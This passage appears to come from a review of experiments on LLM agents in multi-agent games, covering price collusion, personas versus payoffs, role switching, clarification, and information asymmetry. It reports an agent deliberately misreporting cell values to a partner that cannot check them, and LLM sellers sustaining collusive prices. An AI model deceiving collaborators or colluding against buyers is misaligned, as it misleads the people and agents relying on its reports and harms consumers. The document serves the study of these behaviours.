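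The risk indicator also adds some noise, because a market that rises from 11 to 13 and one that holds at 15 can both count as collusive. Average profits would make the three prompts easier to compare with each other and with the other pricing experiments.

### Instructions against collusion

Short changes to a prompt may lower prices as well as raise them. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in its prompts to avoid collusion, but not how to do so. The price charged by two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04. This effect is much stronger than Huang and colleagues' results would suggest, since their agents often continued harmful strategies after a warning.

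The instruction also lowered prices more than necessary. Pricing at 1.47 is not collusion, so the sellers could have obeyed the instruction and still earned a normal profit. At 1.04 they earned almost nothing, as did myopic sellers given the same instruction. A firm would soon notice such losses and remove the sentence. The experiment clearly shows that a stated goal can override this model's tendency to price high, but the agents gave up most of the profit they were supposed to earn.

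In September 2026, Garra compared a milder text with a change in payoffs. In one condition, the sellers read that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices may lead to intervention or penalties, but no penalty ever follows. In another, the program deducts a penalty from each seller's profit when prices stay above the competitive level. The prompt doesn't mention this penalty, so the sellers see only the reduced profit in their history. These conditions correspond to the two mismatched cases in the earlier fee example.

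Each entry below gives the average price over seven runs, with the collusion index in brackets.

| Condition | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) |
| Warning only | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) |
| Hidden penalty only | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) |

Under the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price, but six of the seven runs still ended above that price. The hidden penalty removed most of the excess, and three runs still ended above the competitive price. Under the undercutting prompt, there was no excess to remove, and the average price rose slightly with both the warning and the hidden penalty. The warning may have made the sellers less aggressive in general, or the increase may be due to chance.

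The size of the hidden penalty depends on how far prices exceed the competitive level and for how long. If both sellers held the monopoly price, the penalty would be about 16 per round and each would keep 17, less than the 22 from competing. But moderate collusion would still earn more than competing, since at a common price of 1.65 the penalty is only about 2 and each seller keeps about 27. The sellers' prices ended up well below 1.65, so the penalty did more than remove the reward for charging the monopoly price. Perhaps the sellers lowered their prices when their profit dropped and did not search for the most profitable price under the penalty. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had recognised the hidden rule.

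Garra concludes that changing payoffs disciplines prices more effectively than a warning does. The averages support this, but the ranking depends on how severe the penalty was and how strongly the warning was worded, and he tried only one version of each. He reports no direct test of the difference between the two interventions and calls the estimates exploratory. He also reports no statistically significant price gap between the two prompts under either intervention. With seven runs each, this doesn't show that the gap had closed, and under the warning it was still 0.13.

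No condition combined the warning with the penalty, although a real regulator would normally announce a fine and then collect it. Such a condition would show whether sellers keep heeding a warning once the penalty reduces their profits, and whether they start to ignore one that is never enforced.

Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that even when an instruction works, a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add it, and a regulator would have trouble verifying that it was there. The profit prompt makes regulation harder still, because it contains nothing a regulator could object to. Its instruction to pursue long-run profit and not undermine it is what most firms would want from a pricing agent.

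## Experiments on roles and personas

A pricing agent's role and payoffs usually favor the same actions, since a seller is supposed to make a profit. They conflict when an agent plays a climate activist but earns more by staying silent. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) built games with this kind of conflict to test whether agents follow their payoffs or the character described in their prompt.

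### Four stakeholders

Each game has an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. The industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, the government regulates or does not, the activist campaigns or saves its resources, and the citizen buys cheap or green products. Each agent chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. A payoff table lists every agent's payoff for each of the 16 possible combinations of choices.

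In a scenario about a debt crisis, the industrialist earns 15 if it pollutes and nobody else takes the green option. If the other three all take the green option, it earns 9.5 by polluting and 3 by producing cleanly. Whatever the others do, it earns at least 6.5 more by polluting.

The study has 12 pollution scenarios like this one, in which all four agents rejecting the green option is a Nash equilibrium and all four taking it is not. The reverse is true in the 41 green scenarios, one of which has a carbon tax that makes clean production four times as profitable.

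Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether agents had a persona and whether they saw the payoff table or had to infer their payoffs from a story about the situation. In the personas, the industrialist prefers profit and flexibility but worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation, and the activist organises pressure for ambitious climate action. All four agents in a game used the same model. Each scenario ran five times per condition, giving 60 runs for the pollution scenarios and 205 for the green ones.

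The table shows how often the four choices formed an equilibrium.

| Scenarios and model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 0% | 7% | 65% |
| Pollution, Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Pollution, Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pollution, Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
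| Green, Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 98% | 96% | 53% |
| Green, Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 75% | 96% | 17% |
| Green, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | >99% | 98% | 93% |
| Green, Mistral-7B | 100% | 90% | 98% | 50% |

When agents had personas, almost no run of a pollution scenario reached the equilibrium, even if the agents could read the payoffs. When the agents had no personas and could read the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached it in 39 and 54 of their 60 runs. These are small open models from 2024 or earlier, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Manoranjan and Gaikwad say the pattern has not been tested in larger models.

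They also report that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green, and take this as evidence that personas bias which equilibrium the agents select. But the agents with personas reached equilibrium in the green scenarios, which are the only ones where the all-green outcome is an equilibrium, so the percentage repeats what the table already shows.

The paper's results are also inconsistent about which equilibrium the Qwen models reached without personas. One table lists every equilibrium in a pollution scenario as the polluting outcome, while others list no polluting outcomes. The equilibrium counts behind the table above are consistent with each other.

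### What else changed with the persona

The prompt for agents without a persona described them as players in a strategic game and told them to choose an action based on the payoff information provided. According to the paper's appendix, they also had instructions to reason about best responses and Nash equilibria. Removing the persona therefore also added encouragement to play strategically, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the persona.

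Showing the payoffs also changed two things at once, because the payoff table came with an instruction to identify a Nash equilibrium. The appendix implies that agents with personas received this instruction too. If so, they missed the equilibrium even though they were told to look for it, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that the line about a strategic game explains the whole difference.

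In the condition with no persona and hidden payoffs, agents received instructions to use payoff information they did not have. The low rates in that condition are therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing only the persona.

Agents without personas still have roles, because the names of their actions imply them. For example, the choice between "Mobilize campaigns, media, and protests" and waiting for a better moment identifies the agent as an activist, even if the prompt calls it Player 3. The experiment therefore compares a role with a persona against a role without one. It has no condition in which the agents face the same payoffs with neutral action names.

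Researchers could separate the effect of the persona from that of the strategic instruction by keeping the persona and adding the instruction. Manoranjan and Gaikwad came close to this in a side experiment that tested seven wordings of the personas. One wording told agents that their main objective was to maximise their numerical payoff and that the persona was only for style. However, the paper pools the seven wordings and reports only how much the outcomes varied, with an average of 2.2 to 2.4 kinds of outcome per scenario. A separate equilibrium rate for this wording would be more informative than most of the main results.

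### One holdout among four

A run counts as reaching equilibrium only if all four agents' choices fit together, so the equilibrium rate can be zero even when most agents follow their payoffs. If the industrialist, the government and the citizen always followed the payoffs and the activist always campaigned, the group could miss the equilibrium every time. If each agent independently made the right choice 80% of the time, all four would do so in only $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of runs.

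In one published reply, a Qwen2.5-7B agent playing an industrialist, with a persona and a payoff table, chose to pollute and cited payoffs of 15 and 14 as the reason. The agent followed its payoffs, but its run could still count as a failure because of another agent's choice.

The payoff table also affected groups that never reached equilibrium. In the pollution scenarios with personas, all agents chose the green option in 27 of 60 Llama runs and 35 of 60 Mistral runs when the payoffs were hidden. When the payoffs were shown, neither model produced an all-green run, but in every run at least one agent could still have earned more by switching. Llama's choices therefore changed even though its equilibrium rate barely did, so Manoranjan and Gaikwad's description of Llama as nearly constant across all conditions is accurate only for the equilibrium rate.

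So "overrides" in the paper's title is too strong. The agents with personas seem to have responded to the payoff table, or to the accompanying instruction, without all following it.

### A packer with nothing to pack

In the stakeholder games, agents could take only the actions that belonged to their roles. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can do another agent's job and has a reason to.

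Their warehouse has a picker, which moves items from the shelves to a buffer, and a packer, which ships items from the buffer. An agent gains 10 points for each operation it completes and loses 0.1 points for each second it idles. Packing is faster than picking, so the packer often has nothing to pack. The two agents can't exchange messages, but both see the number of items in the buffer, each other's last action and the scores. The prompt tells them their role names but doesn't tell them to keep to their roles, and the program lets either agent do either job.

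With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer took over picking in nine of ten runs, from the start in four and at the second task in five. With GPT-4o mini, it never did. In one published run, the packer waited until its score reached −18.8, which corresponds to 188 seconds of idling.

Huang and colleagues suggest that packers might stay in their role if there were no penalty, and say this indicates that environmental pressure causes the change of role. But every run had the penalty, so the experiment did not test this claim.

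Removing the penalty might not change much anyway, because the packer also earns 10 points for picking. Suppose picking an item takes $\tau$ seconds. The packer gains 10 points if it picks and loses $0.1\tau$ if it waits, so the advantage of picking is

$$10 + 0.1\tau$$

If picking takes 30 seconds, the advantage is 13 points, and only 3 of them come from the penalty. Without the penalty, a packer that maximises its score should still pick. If researchers removed the penalty and saw no change, that could mean that incentives don't matter, or that the remaining incentive was large enough to keep the packer picking. To remove the packer's direct reason to pick, they would also have to stop awarding it points for picking.

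The study also leaves unclear whether the change of role does any harm. Huang and colleagues define the failure as a change of role that lowers the group's performance, but their risk indicator counts any change. Only one agent can work at each stage at a time, so a packer that picks may be keeping the picker from its job. But if the picker is busy elsewhere or slow to start, the packer may be helping. The study does not report the number of items shipped, which would show whether the change helped or hurt.

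### A planner that does not ask

In one experiment from the same study, agents kept to their roles too closely. Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as one for a trip to a place whose name several towns share. When the model handled these requests on its own, it asked for clarification every time. They then put the model into two pipelines. In one, a planner turns a travel request into an itinerary for four booking agents. In the other, a parser turns a trading request into structured orders for two execution agents.

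In the pipelines, the planner and the parser never asked for clarification, though each received two ambiguous requests, run three times each. One planner settled on "Springfield" without checking which Springfield the user meant, and another confused Rhode Island with Rhodes. A parser turned a general request for ARK funds, a family of investment funds, into orders for specific ones. In the two setups where later agents had enough information to notice the problem, they didn't ask either.

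Huang and colleagues conclude that being part of a pipeline suppresses the model's ability to seek clarification. The role was one of several changes, however:

| | Model alone | Parser in the trading pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Respond to the request | Turn the request into orders |
| Output | Ordinary reply | Structured format |
| Recipient | The user | Two execution agents |
| Chance of an answer | The user can reply | Each agent speaks once |

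Any question from the parser would have gone to the execution agents, which knew no more than the parser about what the user wanted. In the formal model, the links $\mathcal{C}$ changed along with the role. A person whose job gave them no way to contact the customer might also guess.

To narrow this down, researchers could give a single model the parser's instructions and output format but send its reply to the user. If the model still failed to ask, the instructions or the format would be enough to explain the failure without a group of agents. If it asked, they could put it back in the pipeline and add a link to the user.

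Neither arrangement scores the agents, so a change in payoffs cannot explain the result. Huang and colleagues conclude more broadly that agents with fixed roles follow them strictly and often clarify less as a result. Their Gemini packer is an exception, and its payoff rule rewarded leaving the role.

### What would someone in this position do?

Language models may usually produce what a person in the described position would do, rather than work out which action would benefit them most. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) develops an account of this kind. It starts with people, who on this account mostly act by answering three questions, often without noticing: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The questions come from the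 political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. What counts as appropriate depends on context and may be arbitrary, and people learn it largely from what others approve of or punish.

Researchers can build an agent this way in Concordia, a simulator that Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced in 2023. As in a tabletop role-playing game, each agent describes in ordinary language what it is trying to do. A Game Master, which also uses a language model, then decides what happens and what each agent observes next. An agent can answer the three questions in turn from its memory of earlier events, and the last answer becomes its action.

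In simplified form, this splits the agent's policy into steps. If $s$ is its answer about the situation and $c$ its answer about its own character, then

$$\pi_i(a \mid h) = \sum_{s,\,c} \Pr(s \mid h)\,\Pr(c \mid h, s)\,\Pr(a \mid h, s, c)$$

The utility $u_i$ does not appear, so a payoff mentioned in the history influences the action only if it changes the agent's answers. In the warehouse, a falling score would change the packer's action if it led the packer to see the situation as one in which a good worker helps.

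The way language models are trained gives good reason to expect this behavior. They first learn to predict text, much of which describes people acting in character and very little of which consists of 16-row payoff tables. When a prompt describes an activist, the model can draw on a great deal of training text about activists. To follow a payoff table that conflicts with that description, the model has to do a calculation and then give the result more weight than everything else in the prompt.

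The replies in the stakeholder games fit this argument. In one pollution scenario with hidden payoffs, Qwen2.5-7B played an industrialist whose persona included a preference for profit. Its reply acknowledged that immediate economic pressures favoured polluting, but it chose clean production, citing its role as an industrialist, long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility. The model apparently filled in the rest of the character itself, based on how a responsible industrialist talks.

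The account may also explain the oddest result in the study. Without personas and with the payoffs shown, Qwen2.5-32B reached equilibrium in 90% of the pollution runs but only 17% of the green ones. An agent that had become good at following payoffs should have done well in both. Removing the persona may instead have given the agent another character to play, that of a player in a strategic game. Text about such players often shows them pursuing their own interest at the group's expense, and an agent imitating them would often reach the equilibrium in a pollution scenario and miss it in a green one.

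In another example, from Huang and colleagues, a group of trading agents had the primary goal of protecting the user's capital and the secondary goal of following the user's instruction never to sell. Over four rounds, the market news gave them more and more reason to sell, but in four of six runs they never did. A broker with firm orders from a client would hold, whereas an agent that ranked its goals as instructed should have sold.

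### The case for incentives

Someone who thinks incentives drive the agents' behavior could reply that the stakeholder personas were themselves incentives. The activist's persona describes someone who wants ambitious climate action, which is close to a stated goal. The payoff table rewarded something else, and the persona prompt didn't specify which the agent should prefer. An activist that campaigned may therefore have been pursuing its own goal, in which case the experiment would show an agent following a stated goal over a payoff rule.

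This reply works well for the activist but poorly for the industrialist that chose clean production, because the industrialist's persona and payoffs both favoured profit. The industrialist might still have been weighing the future costs of scandal and regulation mentioned in its persona, but the payoff table did not include them.

Incentives could also explain the results for Qwen2.5-32B. In the debt crisis, polluting is best for the industrialist whatever the others do, so it doesn't need to predict their choices. If green choices are worthwhile only when others also make them, agents that can't communicate may fail to reach the equilibrium even though each is trying to earn as much as possible. Researchers could check this by counting the green scenarios in which every agent has one choice that is best whatever the others do, since failures in those scenarios would be hard to attribute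 to poor coordination.

The warehouse experiment supports the incentive explanation more clearly. The packer's role name implied packing, but the scoring rewarded it for picking, and Gemini picked. Leibo and colleagues' appropriateness account can explain this on the grounds that a good colleague helps out when work is short. It can explain GPT-4o mini's behaviour equally well, on the grounds that a packer's job is to pack. This flexibility is a weakness, because almost any action is what somebody in some position would do. The account makes a prediction only if researchers establish beforehand what the model treats as appropriate, for example by asking separate copies what a packer does when the buffer is empty.

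The myopic DeepSeek sellers reached almost exactly the competitive price, which is also easier to explain with incentives. Feedback about profits could have led them to such a precise result, but a general idea of how an impatient seller behaves is unlikely to have done so.

The two accounts overlap. People follow norms partly because others punish those who don't, so there is often an incentive to behave appropriately. Companies also give language models an incentive of this kind when, after training them to predict text, they reward answers that people approve of. An industrialist agent that talks about corporate responsibility may be repeating what earned approval in training, even if such talk earns nothing in the game.

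On present evidence, appropriateness better explains the behaviour of agents that have a vivid character and no clear instruction to maximise a score, as in the stakeholder games. It also fits the trading agents, and the planner that didn't ask, unless the missing link to the user was the cause there. Incentives explain more when the prompt tells agents to pursue a score and they can see from the results how they are doing. Neither explains why a persona's effect on cooperation reversed in some models as the penalties grew in the rescaled prisoner's dilemma.

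The warehouse would be a good setting for testing the accounts against each other. Researchers could reward the packer for picking in half the runs, and in the other half neither reward picking nor penalize idling. Within each half, they could tell some packers that good colleagues help at other stations and tell others that good colleagues stay at their own. If incentives drive the packer, it should pick when picking is rewarded, whatever it has been told about good colleagues. The statement about colleagues should affect its behavior more than the 10 points do if it is instead driven by appropriateness.

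## Experiments on what each agent can see

An agent can act on its role or payoffs only as far as it knows its situation. The warehouse packer could respond to an empty buffer because the program showed it how many items the buffer held. Hiding the payoff table in the stakeholder games limited what agents could see, but the experiments below change what an agent knows about the other agents or the task.

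### One writer or two agents

In many early simulations of conversation, one language model read the descriptions of both characters, including their private aims, and wrote the whole dialogue. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with a simulation in which two separate agents take turns and each sees only its own information.

The experiments used Sotopia, a collection of 90 social situations and 40 characters. Each character has a profile, a secret and a private goal, such as buying a chair for $80 when the seller has advertised it at $100. Five pairs of characters played each situation, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10. In a third version, two agents took turns as before, but each could also read the other's profile, secret and goal.

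| Model | Two agents, private information | Two agents, shared information | One writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

The only difference between the first column and the second is what the agents can see. This difference accounts for about a third of the writer's advantage over agents with private information for GPT-3.5, and nearly nine tenths for Mixtral. The rest comes from replacing two agents with one writer. The comparison has a small flaw, because the prompt for shared information still includes a statement that each agent's goal is visible only to itself, followed by the other agent's goal.

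One task shows how full knowledge makes a simulation look better than it is. Two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In a published example, each list has five names and only Jacob is on both. A character that knew only its own list and picked a name at random would pick Jacob one time in five. When one model writes both characters and sees both lists, one stranger asks about Jacob almost immediately. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the dialogue when one model wrote both characters and 39% of the way through with separate agents.

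In bargaining over a sale, by contrast, sharing the information did not close the gap in goal scores. The single writer's characters reached a deal in 94% of conversations, and the separate agents in 30%. An agent that knows its rival's target price still has the goal of getting a better price for itself, whereas the writer has no stake in either side and can make one character give in. In the formal model, the writer is a single policy that chooses the joint action from the full state, so neither character has its own policy for accepting or refusing an offer.

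Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 dialogues by the single writer and used it for separate agents. The agents now reached a deal in 93% of conversations, but Zhou and colleagues report that they barely improved at finding the shared friend. The model could learn to be agreeable from the dialogues, but it could not learn from them what was on the other agent's list.

In research on risk, a simulation with one writer is therefore likely to understate conflict between agents. A run without a breakdown may show only that the writer tends to produce friendly endings. It isn't always clear which method a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of a small-town simulation by Park and colleagues (2023) to find out, and they found that an early version used something close to a single writer.

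Both models are now old, and better ones may ask better questions and find the shared friend sooner. But the writer would still start with an advantage, because no agent, however capable, can read a list that isn't in its prompt.

### Price cuts that a rival may not notice

Keppo and colleagues reduced one seller's access to its rival's past prices in their two-seller market. Prices settled at about 1.58, 7% above the competitive level, compared with 1.80, or 22% above it, when two patient sellers had equal access to data.

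Their explanation is that a seller cannot punish a price cut it doesn't detect. If $\rho$ is the chance of noticing a cut, the earlier condition for stable collusion becomes

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{u_{\text{dev}} - u_{\text{col}}}{(u_{\text{dev}} - u_{\text{col}}) + \rho\,(u_{\text{col}} - u_{\text{com}})}$$

With the earlier profits of 15, 12 and 10, the right-hand side is $\frac{3}{3 + 2\rho}$. The required discount factor is about 0.94 if sellers notice one cut in ten. If they notice none, it rises to 1, so no seller is patient enough.

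This explains the direction of the result better than its size. In the experimental market, undercutting the monopoly price gains a seller about 7.5 in one round, and a permanent price war costs it about 11.4 in each later round. Under the formula, sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 can keep the monopoly price as long as the chance of noticing a cut is at least about 3%.

The less informed seller also had some indirect information about its rival's price, because every agent saw its own sales. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price to 1.66, the demand formula implies that the other loses about 40% of its sales. A seller that had kept its own price steady could infer from such a drop that its rival had cut its price.

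Perhaps the model did not make this inference. Alternatively, agents with full data may keep prices high partly by copying. A seller that reads a rival's price of 1.80 may post a similar price without reasoning about punishment, and a seller with little price data has less to copy. Researchers could separate the two explanations by alerting the less informed seller whenever its rival cuts its price, without giving it the actual prices. The seller could then punish a cut but would have no number to copy.

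Keppo and colleagues connect the result to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case targeted data sharing between competitors. Limiting such sharing could lower prices under either explanation.

### What the supplier knows about the buyer

More information for one side can also help it against the other. Huang and colleagues had a supplier and a purchaser bargain over a price for up to ten rounds, with the supplier speaking first. The supplier knows its cost $c$, and the purchaser knows the most it can pay, $m$. If they agree on a price $p$ below $m$, the supplier's share of the surplus is

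$$I = \frac{p - c}{m - c}$$

A share of 0.5 splits the surplus equally. The experiment has two blocks, one with a cost of 40 and a ceiling of 120, the other with a cost of 70 and a ceiling of 150. Within each block, the supplier starts out knowing nothing about the purchaser's position, then gets a vague hint that the purchase is urgent, then confirmation that it is urgent and that there are no other suppliers, and finally the ceiling.

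The supplier's share was highest when it knew the ceiling, at 0.56 in the first block and 0.68 in the second. These shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 under an equal split. Knowing the ceiling therefore helped the supplier, but its share was still well below 1, particularly in the first block.

The effect did not grow steadily as the supplier received more information. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first block and raised it in the second. In the second block, a supplier that was told the purchaser was desperate, but not told the purchaser's ceiling, almost never reached a deal. It may have asked for more than the purchaser could pay. Being told the ceiling would prevent this mistake, which could explain why deals resumed at the next level of information.

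A failed deal earns the supplier nothing, but the index leaves failures out. If a supplier got 0.68 of the surplus when it made a deal but made one only a third of the time, its average share would be about 0.23, less than the 0.5 it would get by splitting the surplus equally every time. The index also omits deals at exactly $p = m$, where the supplier takes the entire surplus. Huang and colleagues publish the agreements for each group of three runs but cannot match the groups to the conditions, so no one can correct the shares for failures.

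The two blocks are nearly the same game, since the second adds 30 to both the cost and the ceiling and leaves the surplus at 80. Agents that cared only about profit would have little reason to behave differently, but the hint had opposite effects in the two blocks, and Huang and colleagues report a collapse in agreements only for the second. With three runs per condition, the difference could easily be chance. It could also come from how a supplier picks its price. A supplier that aims for twice its cost would ask for half the surplus in the first block and 88% of it in the second.

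The purchaser's situation also seems to have changed between conditions. According to the paper's appendix, the purchaser is under a tight deadline in the condition with the hint, and knows that it has no other supplier in the next one. If its prompt included these facts, it may have bargained less firmly regardless of what the supplier knew. The last two conditions give the cleanest comparison because the purchaser's position is the same in both. The supplier knows in both that the purchaser is desperate, but it knows the purchaser's ceiling only in the final one.

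### The only agent with a map

When agents exchange messages, what one agent sees depends partly on what others pass on. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry*, gave a piece of news to groups of five agents, either all at once or one agent per round. Fewer agents passed it on when it arrived gradually, perhaps because those who received it late had fewer of the ten rounds left. The agents earned no score for sharing or withholding the news.

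In a relay task by Huang and colleagues, the agent that relays information has an incentive of its own. Two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sends a list of target cells to Agent 1, which can see the whole map. Agent 1 reports the targets and their values to Agent 2, which cannot see the map. Agent 2 picks a cell first, and Agent 1 then picks from the rest. Both agents aim first to maximise the team's total and second to maximise their own score.

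Agent 1 made 128 reports over eight runs of four rounds, and 72 of them (56%) gave the wrong value. Every run contained false reports, and the most common errors were reporting a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

In one published run, each round had one cell of each value. Agent 1 described the cell worth 1 as worth 2 and gave the cell worth 2 a lower value. Agent 2 took the first cell every time, and Agent 1 took the second:

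| | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported in the run | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| If Agent 1 had been honest and Agent 2 had taken the best cell | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The false reports did not lower the team's score, since the best two cells in a round are worth 3 points whichever agent takes them. Agent 1 therefore followed its two goals in the right order. The run counts as a failure because the risk indicator is based on whether the reports were true, not on the team's score.

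Huang and colleagues call the behaviour deception and attribute it to the private goal and to Agent 2's inability to check. But they describe only one condition, in which Agent 1 always had a private goal and Agent 2 never had the map. The experiment therefore doesn't show what either feature contributed. The indicator also counts every wrong value as a misreport, including any copying errors.

The pattern of false reports is some evidence of strategy. They are concentrated on the two most valuable cells, and Agent 1 got the better cell in all four rounds, which random errors would not produce. An agent that swapped the top two values in every round would make false reports exactly half the time, not far from the observed 56%. Of the nine false reports in the published run, eight helped steer Agent 2 away from the best cell. The ninth looks like a mistake, because it described a hazard worth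 −1 as worth 1. This gained Agent 1 nothing, and the team would have lost 2 points if Agent 2 had gone there.

Messages can also become inaccurate when no agent has a private score. In another experiment from the same study, an engineer agent interprets a technical report, a designer turns that interpretation into an advertisement without seeing the report, and a product manager polishes the result. GPT-5 scored the final text for drift from the original, from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (fabricated). Average scores for the five products were between 5.7 and 7.3. Of the 61 recorded errors, 32 were omissions and 24 were exaggerations.

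This is only a rough guide to the relay's error rate, because copying four numbers is much easier than summarising a report, and an advertising designer's role invites exaggeration. A better control would be the same relay without the secondary goal. Agent 1 would then have no reason to prefer one cell over another as long as the team took the best two, and any remaining false reports would provide an estimate of the error rate.

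### Workers who can read the whole request

An agent can also see too much. In a third experiment by Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a market report on a new coffee shop, and an allocator divides the work among three workers. The allocator reads the user's request in both versions of the experiment, but the workers read it in only one. GPT-5 scored how much the workers duplicated each other's work on a scale from 1 to 10.

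Duplication was notably higher when the workers could read the request. Each version was run three times on each of three requests, and all 18 runs had some duplication. One request asked only for a competitor analysis and pricing ideas based on it, which suited two workers better than three. The allocator could have left one worker idle but did not, and the three runs with the request visible to everyone scored 6, 7 and 8.

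Each worker knew the whole job but could not see what the others were writing, because all of them wrote only once. A worker assigned to cover competitors might add a section on pricing because the user wanted one. The duplication doesn't come from rivalry, since the workers had no private payoff.

The user's request is also an instruction to write a report, so a worker that sees it has both the allocator's narrow instructions and the user's broad ones. The experiment may therefore have changed the workers' stated goal as well as their local observation. To separate the two, researchers could show the workers a neutral description of the project or the tasks assigned to other workers. Showing them the other tasks would also let them see more, but would probably reduce duplication.

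### When checking changes behaviour

In the relay, Agent 1 has a reason to misreport only because it has a private goal and Agent 2 has no map to check the report against. Agent 1 would gain nothing by influencing Agent 2's choice without the private goal, and a false report would not change that choice if Agent 2 had the map. Researchers could test this with four versions of the task, varying whether Agent 1 has the private goal and whether Agent 2 has the map. Deliberate false reports should be common only in the version with a private goal and no map.

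The pricing formula has the same structure. It multiplies the chance that other sellers notice a price cut by the loss that follows, so halving either weakens the threat by the same amount. If sellers never notice cuts, threatening a harsher price war deters nobody. An experiment that changed only the size of the punishment in such a market would find no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the agents ignore incentives.

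A private payoff can also matter where others can check. In the processor queue, all three agents saw every favour, but A and C still shut B out because B had no move that would stop them. Checking protects an agent only if it can act on what it learns, as Agent 2 could by choosing a different cell.

Letting agents see more can also do harm. A map would let Agent 2 detect a partner's false reports, but a full record of prices lets colluding sellers detect when one of them makes a price cut that buyers want. Whether agents should see more of each other therefore depends on whether the system's designers want them to cooperate.

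## Experiments that change the model

Researchers can also change the agents' model while keeping the prompts, payoffs and observations the same. In the warehouse experiment, under the same scoring, the packer usually took over picking with Gemini 2.5 Flash but never did with GPT-4o mini.

Replacing the model comes closer than any other experiment to changing the policy alone. The weights change, but the prompt, sampling settings and surrounding code stay the same. In the opening round, the old and new models receive the same text, so any consistent difference in their actions comes from the models. After that, their histories can differ too. In a pricing simulation, if the new model sets an opening price of 15 where the old one set 12, every seller sees different prices in round two than in the old model's run. If all the sellers use the new model, each also faces different rivals. Researchers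 could avoid this by giving both models the same recorded history and comparing their next prices.

However, changing the weights can change several traits that researchers would like to study separately. One model may behave differently from another because it calculates better, because its developer trained it to be cooperative, or because it takes instructions more literally.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found a large difference between models. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice, with six sets of payoffs from an earlier experiment on people. When the first player cooperated, people cooperated 15% to 50% of the time, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o cooperated at least 90% of the time with every set. With the same prompts, o3-mini and o4-mini almost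 never cooperated. These are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, so they may have calculated that defecting gives a higher payoff. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o as a helpful assistant may also have made it generous. The answer format could also explain the difference, because GPT-4o had to reply within 20 characters, which left no room to compare payoffs.

### A smaller model and a simpler program

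Keppo and colleagues replaced one of the two patient 32-billion-parameter sellers in their market with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The average price was 1.78, or 21% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two large models. The sellers took 458 rounds on average to settle, instead of 195.

In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and ended at about 1.75, while the smaller one tried different prices before settling at about 1.80. At those prices, the demand formula gives earnings of about 34 for the larger model and 30 for the smaller one per round, compared with 22 from competing. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader and the smaller as a follower, and warn that such differences in capability may stabilise collusion. The result more clearly supports the narrower claim that this difference did not prevent high prices.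 Both sellers were versions of DeepSeek-R1 and may behave similarly in many ways, and the experiment did not pair two 14-billion-parameter models to show how the smaller model prices against another of the same size.

Keppo and colleagues also paired the language model with a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the price it charged, using the profit it earned and the estimated value of the situation that followed.

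The Q-learning programs first trained against each other. One program then played against the language model, either with its Q-table frozen or while continuing to learn. Prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds in any of the ten runs of either version. They ended about 2% above the competitive level with the frozen table and 8% above with continued learning.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing the two kinds of seller disrupts collusion entirely. Their evidence supports this more strongly for the stability of prices than for their level. For runs that never settled, they report the lower of the two prices in the last round, so the average price was at least that high. This lower price was 8%, which is still above the 7% average for two language models with unequal data.

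A learning program also tries random prices, which makes it harder to settle. Its chance of choosing at random after $t$ rounds is $e^{-0.004t}$. If the count restarted when the program was paired with the language model, the program would still make about two random choices in the last 100 of 1,000 rounds. One choice far from the rival's price would break the 100 rounds of similar prices that count as settling. The frozen program made no random choices and did not settle either, so random choices can't be the whole explanation.

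The Q-learning program and the language model differ in more than their policies. The Q-learning program has no prompt and uses numerical payoffs to update its table. It receives only the last round's prices, whereas the language model receives up to 100 rounds of history.

### Training a motive into the model

Lu and colleagues tried to change an agent's motives without replacing the whole model. In a study first published in July 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, training one version further on 400 examples of self-interested play and another on 400 examples of moral play. Each example contained the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a worked calculation and the best choice.

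The self-interested agent in the examples maximises its own expected payoff. The moral agent also considers what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy:

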